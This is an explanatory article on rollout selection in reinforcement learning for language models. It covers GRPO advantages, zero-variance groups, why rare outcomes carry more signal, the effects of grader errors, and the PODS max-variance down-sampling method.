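# Rollout selection: training language models on a chosen part of their sampled responses

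## How reinforcement learning uses sampled responses, and what each phase costs

Rollout selection trains large language models by reinforcement learning on only some of the responses they produce. The model writes several responses to each problem, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. The model usually learns from all of the responses. Rollout selection keeps only some, most often those whose scores contrast most, on the grounds that some responses carry much more information than others and that learning from each one takes memory and time.

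A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the model being trained. All the rollouts for one prompt in one training step form a *group*.

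The earlier stages of training, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, use fixed text, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data. Because every update changes the model, the next batch has to come from the new version. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) surveyed about eighty methods in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* and identified this repeated sampling as the main computational bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

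### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model samples $n$ rollouts for each prompt. Because it samples each token randomly, its attempts at the same problem differ. Some reach the right answer, while others go wrong in the first line or the last. A reward function then gives each rollout a number. In the simplest case this is a *verifiable reward*, which a rule computes without human judgement, such as 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

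In practice, rewards often depend on more than correctness. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on keeping the set of rollouts with the greatest reward variance, gave one point for a correct answer, one for the required format, and up to one more, in quarter-point steps, for correctly placed formatting tags.

The training program next turns rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its group. The optimizer uses the advantages to update the parameters, the system copies the new parameters to the sampling hardware, and the next step starts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the most common way of computing advantages. It trained a seven-billion-parameter model with 64 rollouts per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and made one update per round of sampling.

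### From rewards to a gradient

Let $r(y)$ be the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training tries to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$. Differentiating this directly leaves a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ gets around the difficulty, because it turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself samples:

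$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient, which dates to work by Williams in 1992. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert interprets a formula of this form as the product of a direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely and a number for how good the response was. A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so an ordinary pass through the network is enough to compute it.

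Raw rewards can make the gradient estimate noisy. Suppose rewards are 0 and 1, and someone adds 100 to all of them. The task and the expected gradient stay the same, but every rollout, right or wrong, now contributes a large push towards its own repetition. These pushes of about 100 cancel only on average, so with a handful of samples they don't cancel, and they obscure the useful difference of 1 between right and wrong rollouts.

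Subtracting a *baseline* $b$ from every reward removes this common part. This does not change the expected gradient, because the term subtracted is $b$ times $\sum_y \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof for any baseline that does not depend on the response. The natural choice is the model's expected reward on that prompt, since a rollout's gradient term then raises its probability if its reward was above that expectation and lowers it if the reward was below.

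How to get that expectation is a practical question. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind the first widely used chat models, trains a second network, the value model, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* objects that the second network is usually about as large as the first, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. The alternative there, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has no value model. It takes the average reward of the group as the baseline and also divides by the group's standard deviation:

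$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j - \mu)^2}.$$

Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$, including the sensible steps in a failed solution. The baseline also includes the rollout's own reward. Before the division by $\sigma$, this only scales the expected gradient by $1 - 1/n$, without changing its direction. An older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, avoids this scaling by averaging only over the other rollouts.

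Dropping the value model means training needs more samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because the advantage is meaningful only in comparison with the other responses to that prompt.

### A group of eight

If two of eight rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the negative ones to −3.46, but each correct rollout has three times the weight of a wrong one.

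If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). Either way, every rollout effectively has an advantage of zero. The same happens when all eight are right. Such a *zero-variance group* takes its full share of sampling time but yields no update from the reward.

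These groups are common. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ (its *success rate*), the chance that $n$ independent rollouts all succeed or all fail is $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For eight rollouts, this is about 10% at a success rate of 25%, but 66% at a success rate of 5% or 95%. Using 64 rollouts instead of 8 lowers the 66% to about 4% but takes eight times as much sampling.

### The clipped objective

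GRPO does not apply the advantage-weighted gradient bare. It maximizes an objective inherited from PPO,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big).$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current parameters divided by its probability under the frozen copy of the model that generated the rollout. Right after sampling, the two copies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the REINFORCE gradient with advantages in place of rewards, averaged over tokens. The ratio starts to matter when the optimizer makes several updates on the same batch, because the rollouts then come from a slightly outdated model.

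*Clipping* limits how far those repeated updates can go. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, then once a token from a correct rollout has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling time, making it even more likely no longer increases the objective, and its gradient drops to zero. The same happens to a token from a wrong rollout once it is 20% less likely. The limit applies only in the direction the advantage favours. If a token from a wrong rollout has become much *more* likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient that makes the token less likely is kept in full. Xu and colleagues call this principle "slow to adopt, quick to abandon". With a single update per round of sampling, as in *DeepSeekMath*, clipping has almost no effect.

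The original objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. This penalty still has a gradient in a zero-variance group, but that gradient contains no information about the task. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, and Xu and colleagues set the weight to zero in five of their six experimental settings.

### Sampling and updating load the hardware differently

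To generate each token, a graphics processor (GPU) has to read the model's weights from memory, along with the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. It does relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of generation, as *SortedRL* (2026) points out. Sampling many rollouts in parallel helps because the GPU can then use each read of the weights for all of them.

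During an update, the tokens already exist, so the GPUs can process them in parallel. But the GPUs must keep the network's intermediate values for every token in memory until the backward pass has used them. They must also store gradients and full-precision optimizer states, and synchronize gradients and parameters with each other.

Xu and colleagues measured both phases while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs. Going from 8 to 512 rollouts cut the sampling time per token 21-fold, after which the gain levelled off. If response lengths stay the same, sampling 64 times as many rollouts therefore takes about three times as long. Updates, however, ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per GPU.

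The usual way around the memory limit is *gradient accumulation*. The gradient of a batch is a sum over its rollouts, so the training program can compute it in pieces. It runs a small batch forward and backward, adds the result to a running total, frees the memory, and repeats with the next small batch, changing the parameters only at the end. Apart from rounding, the update is the same as if the whole batch had fitted in memory. Accumulation takes longer because the pieces run one after another, and Xu and colleagues add that it increases communication between GPUs. In their multi-GPU experiments, an update took 16 accumulation steps with all 512 rollouts for a prompt, and four when only 128 of them were kept.

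The hardware argument for selecting rollouts after scoring them is that sampling in bulk uses few resources per rollout, while memory limits the update. A trainer can therefore sample a large pool of $n$ rollouts and update on only $m$ of them.

### How the balance shifts

The argument is sound for that set-up because grade-school solutions are short. Sampling takes little computation per token, but the total can be large when responses are long. With responses of up to 16,000 tokens, sampling can take 70% of the computation according to *SortedRL*, and one round of it for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically lasts 15 to 20 minutes. Gholipour and colleagues found that sampling's share also grew with longer reasoning within a single system, from 49% of the average step on their base workload to 58% on a version with longer reasoning. The earlier measurements they collect range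 from about 70% to over 90%.

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that sampling took at least half the training time even for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four A40 GPUs. It also reports that, beyond a certain batch size, sampling time grew in proportion to the number of rollouts, which means that larger batches no longer reduced the time per rollout.

Part of the time in a training step is spent waiting for the slowest responses. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes a training step of Llama 3.1 8B in which 99% of the responses were complete within 30 seconds and the last one finished after about 123 seconds. A system that waits for every response before updating the model is idle for much of that time.

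Sampling can use a lot of memory. When sampling and training share the same devices, the KV cache has to fit in memory alongside the weights, gradients and optimizer states. *NgramRL* (2026) treats this as a basic constraint on any attempt to speed up sampling.

Selecting rollouts after scoring shortens only the update, so it speeds up a step less when sampling takes more of the time. Suppose a step consists only of sampling and updating, and update time is proportional to the number of rollouts used. Keeping a quarter of the rollouts then makes a step 1.6 times as fast if sampling takes half of it, 1.29 times if sampling takes 70%, and 1.08 times if it takes 90%. So on long reasoning tasks, a large gain from this kind of selection would have to come mostly from needing fewer steps, which depends on how well the model learns from the rollouts kept.

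System design can also shift the balance between sampling time and update time, in either direction. Speculative decoding, in which a cheap procedure drafts several tokens and the model checks them in one pass, shortens sampling and so raises the update's share of the step. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), it made sampling 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, but whole steps only 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast, because the other stages took as long as before. Asynchronous systems run sampling and the update at the same time, usually on separate GPUs. The slower phase limits their speed, so trimming the update saves time only if the update is the slower phase. Because the phases overlap, some rollouts come from an older version of the model than the one they update, which makes the training partly *off-policy*.

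### Where a selection can enter

Wang and colleagues describe a general training loop that allows selection at two points, after drawing the prompts and after scoring the responses. A trainer can also select during sampling or from a store of old rollouts.

Before sampling, a program can leave prompts out or decide how many rollouts each one gets. It must rely on predictions, typically based on rewards from earlier steps, but skipping a prompt saves all the compute that sampling it would have used. This may be why researchers have worked more on selection before sampling. Gholipour and colleagues count seventeen methods that filter or select prompts and five that select among finished rollouts. During sampling, a program can stop a rollout partway to avoid generating the remaining tokens, but it may cut off an answer that would have been right.

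After scoring, a program can compare the actual rewards instead of predicting them. The sampling is already done, however, so selection at this point directly saves computation only in the update. Finally, a program can store rollouts and reuse them in later steps, for example to replace a zero-variance group. Stored rollouts need no new sampling, but they come from an earlier version of the model, and the older they are, the more the ratio $\rho$ has to correct.

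## Why contrasting and rare outcomes carry more learning signal

The case for rollout selection is that rollouts contribute very unequally to an update, so discarding three quarters of them can lose much less than three quarters of the information. Prompts that the model solves only some of the time tend to produce larger updates than prompts it almost always solves or almost always fails. On a single prompt, a rollout with the rarer outcome tends to contribute more than one with the common outcome. Both claims follow from short calculations, but these rest on assumptions that can fail, including that the grader is right.

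### Nearly constant rewards make learning slow

A zero-variance group produces no update from the reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved something more general: the expected gradient on a prompt is small whenever the rewards of the model's responses are nearly constant. Their bound is

$$\|\nabla_\theta J_x\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma_x\,\mathrm{SD}_x^{2/3},$$

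where $J_x$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, $\mathrm{SD}_x$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses, $L$ is the response length, and $\gamma_x$ limits how strongly the model's raw token scores react to its parameters.

The bound applies no matter how low the reward is. When a model fails a problem on nearly every attempt, it gets almost no gradient from that problem, even though it has a lot to learn from it. This happens because the policy gradient weights each response by its probability, so an excellent response that the model almost never writes contributes almost nothing.

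Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts whose rewards were nearly constant and well below the best possible. Reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts, and raising the learning rate or the sampling temperature did not solve the problem. Adam, the usual optimizer, did not solve it either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and these prompts contribute a negligible share of that gradient. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped, because it can raise the probability of a good answer that the model would hardly ever sample. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

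Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when reward variance is low, the gradient starts small and grows slowly. The higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the objective is flat around the starting point. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts.

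They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with different reward models, which are networks that score responses in place of a rule. All the reward models used the same scale. One ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar scores, with a reward variance of 0.11. Five less accurate ones had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A stronger reward model stood in for the true reward, which rose much more slowly in training with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the other five. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward.

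This is good evidence that nearly constant rewards slow training, but weaker evidence for ranking the remaining prompts. Because of the cube root, moderate differences have little effect on the minimum time. If the success rate on every prompt fell from 50% to 10%, the minimum time would rise by a factor of only 1.4. The experiment compared reward models on the same prompts, so it did not test choosing among prompts or rollouts.

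### Why the peak is at a 50% success rate

With 0/1 rewards, the reward variance on a prompt is $p(1-p)$. It is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and greatest at $p = 0.5$. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* derives a corresponding bound for GRPO without the drift penalty. Each rollout contributes its advantage times the gradient of its probability ratio. If none of those ratio gradients is longer than some constant $M$, the group's gradient cannot be longer than $M$ times the average absolute advantage. When a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds, that average is

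$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The paper uses rewards of +1 and −1, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the bound becomes $M\sigma$. With rewards of 1 and 0, $\sigma$ is half as large and the bound becomes $2M\sigma$. The bound's value is the same in both cases because GRPO's normalization cancels the scale of the rewards.

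For a group of eight responses, the average absolute advantage is 1 with four successes, 0.87 with two and 0.66 with one. The decline is gradual because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the average would fall to 75% of its maximum with two successes and 44% with one.

Other derivations give the same peak. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a bound proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which it presents as "a simplified intuition" rather than a full theory of training. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the difference between the initial policy and the best policy under a drift penalty. That difference is zero when the success rate is 0 or 1.

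Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, list four quantities that peak at an even split between successes and failures: the entropy of the reward, the chance that a group has mixed outcomes, the average squared leave-one-out advantage, and the number of ways to pair a success with a failure. A group of eight responses has 16 such pairs with four successes, 15 with three or five, and 7 with one or seven. The agreement among the four quantities is unsurprising, because all are concave functions that treat success and failure symmetrically, and any such function has a maximum at one half.

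Zhu and colleagues also caution that the success rate does not determine the length of the gradient by itself. An expression from Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, shows what else matters. Let $\bar g_+$ be the average gradient of the successful rollouts' log probabilities and $\bar g_-$ the average for the failures. With 0/1 rewards and no clipping, the group's gradient has length

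$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\|\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\|.$$

The first factor peaks at one half. The second depends on how right and wrong responses to the prompt differ, and could be several times larger on a hard prompt than on a medium one.

In direct tests, prompts with intermediate success rates worked best, though the tests don't locate the best rate precisely. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. It selected prompts with predicted success rates near 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and 0.5 gave the best results. But the predictions were imperfect, so aiming for 0.7 filled the batches with prompts that the model always solved, and aiming for 0.3 brought in too many that it never solved. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that zero-variance groups are a waste. In *Learning as Reasoning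 Unfolds*, giving extra rollouts to the prompts with the highest reward variance worked better than choosing prompts at random or by difficulty, again on a three-billion-parameter model.

### Why the rarer outcome counts for more on a single prompt

*Speeding up RL with high-leverage samples* (Goel and Li, 2026) gives the clearest derivation for rollouts to the same prompt. Goel and Li wrote it for Applied Compute, which sells reinforcement-learning training and so has a commercial interest in the result. The first part of the derivation needs no special assumptions.

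Take the gradient of a response's log probability, $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and average it over successful responses only:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)\mid r=1] = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y:\,r(y)=1}\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla\!\!\sum_{y:\,r(y)=1}\pi(y) = \frac{\nabla p}{p}.$$

The last step uses the fact that the probabilities of all successful responses add up to $p$. Over all responses together, the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline is harmless. So the average over failures has to be

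$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)\mid r=0] = -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}.$$

Both averages lie along $\nabla p$, the direction that raises the success rate, but they differ in length. At a success rate of 10%, the average success contributes $10\,\nabla p$ and the average failure about $-1.1\,\nabla p$.

The difference makes sense given where the probability moves. An update that makes one failed response less likely spreads the lost probability over all the other responses, most of which are also failures. Making a successful response more likely takes most of the added probability from failures.

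A single rollout's gradient also contains a lot of noise unrelated to success, such as the effect of the model's choice between two equivalent phrasings. Let $V$ be the variance of this noise, summed over all parameters. Goel and Li assume that $V$ is the same for successes and failures. The signal-to-noise ratio is then $\|\nabla p\|/(p\sqrt V)$ for a success and $\|\nabla p\|/((1-p)\sqrt V)$ for a failure. At $p = 0.1$, the ratio is nine times as high for a success as for a failure. Averaging $k$ independent rollouts improves the ratio only by a factor of $\sqrt k$, so it takes 81 failures to match one success.

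*Leverage* expresses this as a number of effective samples:

$$\text{leverage of a success} = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad \text{leverage of a failure} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.1$, a success has a leverage of 9 and a failure has a leverage of 1/9. The average leverage over all rollouts to a prompt is always 1, and each rollout's leverage equals the square of its GRPO advantage. Under the equal-noise assumption, leverages add up. Of 100 rollouts at a 10% success rate, the ten successes have a total leverage of 90 and the ninety failures a total of 10. A trainer who kept only the successes would lose a tenth of the information but update on nine tenths fewer rollouts. At a 50% success rate, every rollout has a leverage of 1, so there is no benefit to choosing among them.

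Under the same assumption, Goel and Li found that the least noisy unbiased estimate of the direction $\nabla p$ uses weights proportional to $1-p$ for each success and $-p$ for each failure. These are GRPO's advantages before GRPO divides them all by $\sigma$.

### Is the noise really equal?

Goel and Li assume that successful and failed rollouts are equally noisy, but they do not measure the noise. They argue that only a few tokens in a rollout affect whether it succeeds, while every token adds noise, so the total noise should depend little on the outcome. They also point out that the assumption reproduces GRPO and led them to a faster training method. Neither point is strong support, since a wrong assumption can lead to a useful algorithm.

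The assumption that successes and failures are equally noisy could plausibly fail. Longer rollouts have more tokens and so more noise. If failures are twice as long as successes and the tokens' contributions are roughly independent, failures have twice the noise variance, and it takes 162 of them to match a success at $p=0.1$, not 81. Improbable wording has the opposite effect if it is more common in rare successes than in failures. The gradient of a token's log probability is close to zero when the model was nearly certain to write that token and larger when the token was improbable, so those successes are noisier and their true leverage is lower.

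In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rollout's reward correlated with the length of its gradient, averaged over tokens. They sampled 16 rollouts for each of 600 questions at three stages of training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and detected no correlation, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.79 across two ways of combining the questions. This evidence is indirect and only mildly reassuring, because the test could have missed a correlation and averaging over tokens removes the effect of response length, which is one of the more likely problems.

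The effect of unequal noise depends on the success rate $p$. One success is worth $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2 \frac{V_0}{V_1}$ failures, where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the noise variances of failures and successes. At $p=0.1$, successes would lose their advantage only if their noise variance were 81 times that of failures, which is hard to believe. At $p=0.4$, a factor of 2.25 is enough. Preferring the rarer outcome is therefore fairly safe when that outcome is rare, but doubtful when the group is close to balanced.

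### Medium prompts and rare rollouts

The two results concern different questions, although they can seem to conflict. One favours prompts with a 50% success rate, and the other gives the highest leverage to successes on prompts that the model almost never solves. Expressing both results in a common unit makes the difference clear.

The log-odds of the success rate $p$ are $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so $\nabla p = p(1-p)\nabla z$. The average gradient is therefore $(1-p)\nabla z$ for a success and $-p\,\nabla z$ for a failure. The difference between them is $\nabla z$, which is also the second factor in the expression from Kim and colleagues, except that they average over tokens. If $\nabla z$ has the same length on every prompt and the noise is equal, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $(1-p)^2$ for a success and $p^2$ for a failure. This is a rollout's "worth" in the table.

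| Success rate | Leverage of a success | Worth of a success | Worth of a failure | Average worth per rollout sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The last column, which equals $p(1-p)$, is the one to use when choosing which prompts to sample. On average, a rollout on a 50% prompt carries nearly three times as much signal as one on a 10% prompt. When the rollouts already exist and the limit is the size of the update, the signal in each individual rollout matters instead. A success on the 10% prompt then carries more signal than three rollouts from the 50% prompt, though it takes ten attempts on average to get one.

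Leverage measures a rollout against the average for its own prompt, so it is misleading for comparing rollouts across prompts. From a prompt with a 10% success rate to one with a 2% success rate, the leverage of a success rises from 9 to 49, but its worth rises only from 0.81 to 0.96.

The comparison across prompts also depends heavily on $\nabla z$ having the same length for every prompt, which there is no general reason to expect. If the log-odds of a 10% prompt were twice as sensitive to the parameters as those of a 50% prompt, its average worth would quadruple to 0.36 and it would be the better prompt to sample. The comparison within a prompt does not depend on this assumption, because all the rollouts share the same $\nabla z$.

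### Reward variance and gradient noise

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the rewards, which Razin and colleagues warn against confusing with gradient noise in a footnote to their 2025 paper. Gradient noise is the random error in the estimated gradient and should be low, whereas reward variance should be high because there are no advantages without it.

Signal and noise are easy to confuse here because $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate, appears in expressions for both. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the baseline is the group mean, the noise that a prompt with $n$ rollouts adds to the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)\frac{n-1}{n^2}$. They concluded that prompts with middling success rates need more rollouts to average the noise away. Others give the same advice because these prompts have a strong signal. Noise alone would be a poor guide, because a prompt that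 the model never solves adds neither noise nor information to the gradient.

The usefulness of a gradient estimate depends on its signal-to-noise ratio. Before division by $\sigma$, the expected gradient is $\nabla p$, which is proportional to $p(1-p)$ if $\nabla z$ is constant. With equal noise, the standard deviation of the estimate is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Going from a 10% to a 50% success rate therefore multiplies the signal by 2.8 and the noise by 1.7, so the ratio rises by a factor of 1.7. *SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that the signal-to-noise ratio falls as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%, and extends the result to several algorithms, including PPO and GRPO.

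Reward variance can be high even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a grader ignores the response and tosses a coin. Reward variance is then as high as possible on every prompt, but the success rate is 50% whatever the model writes, so $\nabla p$ is zero and the estimated gradient is entirely noise.

### A bound on the gradient is not a forecast of speed

The coin also shows the limits of the bound $M\sigma$. An upper bound can prove that a gradient is small, but not that it is large. The bound is therefore a good reason to avoid prompts with nearly constant rewards, but a much weaker reason to rank the rest by variance. The minimum time in the 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues has the same limitation, because high variance removes one cause of slow learning but may leave others. Their theorem also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, although their experiments used ordinary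 sampled gradients.

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* overlooks this when it derives a formula for its own speed-up. The derivation treats the minimum time as the actual time. It also models reward variance with a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, whereas the variance of +1/−1 rewards cannot exceed 1. With the paper's experimental settings, the formula allows a speed-up of at most 1.55-fold, but the measured saving in rollouts on Qwen2.5-3B was 2.3-fold. The formula therefore does not explain the measured saving, though the method may well work.

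A large, accurate gradient shows only how to improve on the current prompt at the current moment, and that improvement may not transfer to other problems. A prompt's value also changes as the model does. For this reason, Kim and colleagues keep prompts with success rates from 12.5% to 75%, even though their formula treats hard and easy prompts symmetrically. They reason that as the model improves, hard prompts move towards intermediate success rates, where prompts are informative, while easy prompts move away from them.

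In at least one case, more signal did not help. *Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when to intervene and when to abstain, and found no meaningful improvement over the starting model. Many groups had identical rewards, so undertraining was a plausible explanation. But when a further experiment substantially increased the usable signal, performance stayed at the same level.

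### When the grader is wrong

Preferring rare outcomes can also favor grading errors, because these are rare too. On a hard prompt, they can make up a large share of the few responses marked correct.

Suppose the model solves a prompt 2% of the time, and the grader accepts all correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 rollouts, 200 are correct, and 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones are graded as correct, so about a third of the graded successes are false. With groups of eight, about 21% of groups contain at least one graded success, and 31% of those groups contain no correct response. A filter that discards zero-variance groups keeps all the groups whose only graded successes are false.

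Selection by reward does not distinguish false successes from true ones, so it raises the share of both. In this example, false successes make up about 1% of the rollouts but 16% of an update with equal numbers of graded successes and failures. GRPO gives them the same 16% share of the total absolute advantage even without selection. But selection also discards many correctly graded failures, which often contain the same mistakes as the false successes. Training on those failures would have made the mistakes less likely.

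If the errors are random, with every wrong answer having the same 1% chance of passing, the expected gradient keeps its direction. The graded success rate is $\tilde p = p + 0.01(1-p)$, and its gradient is $0.99\,\nabla p$. But the average gradient of each graded success falls from $\nabla p/p$ to $0.99\,\nabla p/\tilde p$. The next table repeats the earlier calculation with this lower average and the same noise.

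| True success rate | Graded successes that are false | Leverage computed from the grades | Worth with a perfect grader | Worth with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 8% | 8 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 2% | 33% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 90 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

If the grader were perfect, a success would be more valuable the rarer it was. But this grader sometimes accepts wrong answers, so the value of a success peaks at a success rate of about 10% and falls sharply below that, while the computed leverage keeps rising. The rule therefore assigns the most leverage where successes are least reliable. Wrongly rejected answers cause a similar problem on prompts that the model nearly always solves, where they look like rare and valuable failures.

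Systematic grading errors are worse than random ones. If the grader accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common, and the error rate rises as the model learns. Rule-based rewards reduce this risk but do not remove it, because a rule that compares final answers also rewards a lucky guess or two mistakes that cancel. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model because they argue that rule-based verifiers eliminate the concern about miscalibrated rewards. On a yes/no question, a guess succeeds half the time, which is the success rate that variance-based selection ranks highest. Kim and colleagues removed such questions from one of their training sets, though their stated reason was to make the set harder.

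Experiments by Razin and colleagues in 2025 show that widely varying scores can fail to improve the true reward when they are often wrong. Among four publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every language model they trained. It also produced the largest rise in the reward used for training, but because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a higher true reward. In their main experiment, the average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise in true reward better than variance alone, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.83. The experiments used learned reward models and trained on all the rollouts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to selection with a rule-based grader.

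## Choosing the subset with the greatest reward variance

PODS (Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling) shrinks a pool of scored rollouts by keeping the subset with the greatest reward variance. This is an obvious choice if contrasting rewards provide most of the learning signal. Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released the method in April 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

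PODS adds one step to GRPO. Once the $n$ rollouts for a prompt have their rewards, a selection rule picks $m$ of them, and the optimizer maximizes the clipped objective over those $m$ only. The advantages come from the mean and standard deviation of the kept rollouts, which worked better in a test than the statistics of the whole pool. Any rule that returns $m$ rollouts fits this scheme. Max-variance selection, the rule that Xu and colleagues recommend, returns

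$$S^* = \arg\max_{|S|=m} \mathrm{Var}(S), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in S} r_i^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in S} r_i\Big)^2 .$$

A trainer can use this method in two ways. If an update has room for only 16 rollouts, the trainer can sample 64 and update on a selected 16. Each step then takes longer than an ordinary GRPO step, so the selected rollouts must improve the model enough to justify the extra time. Alternatively, a trainer who already uses gradient accumulation to update on 512 rollouts can update on only 128 of them. This shortens each step but loses whatever the other 384 would have contributed.

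Xu and colleagues tried both. In the second kind of experiment, the program sampled 128 rollouts and kept 32, and it did this four times. The 128 rollouts used in the update were therefore not necessarily the max-variance subset of all 512.

### Why only the extremes matter

There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 rollouts out of 64, too many for a program to compare. But Xu and colleagues prove that, for some $k$ between 0 and $m$, the $k$ highest and $m-k$ lowest rewards form a subset of size $m$ with the greatest possible variance. With $m=16$, that leaves only 17 candidates.

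To see why, fix all but one of the kept rewards and let the last one, $x$, vary. The variance of the set is then

$$\frac{m-1}{m^2}\,(x-c)^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $c$ is the mean of the other $m-1$ rewards. This is a parabola with its lowest point at $c$, so moving $x$ further from $c$ on the same side always raises the variance. There is no reason to keep a rollout from the middle of the ranking if a more extreme one on the same side is available.

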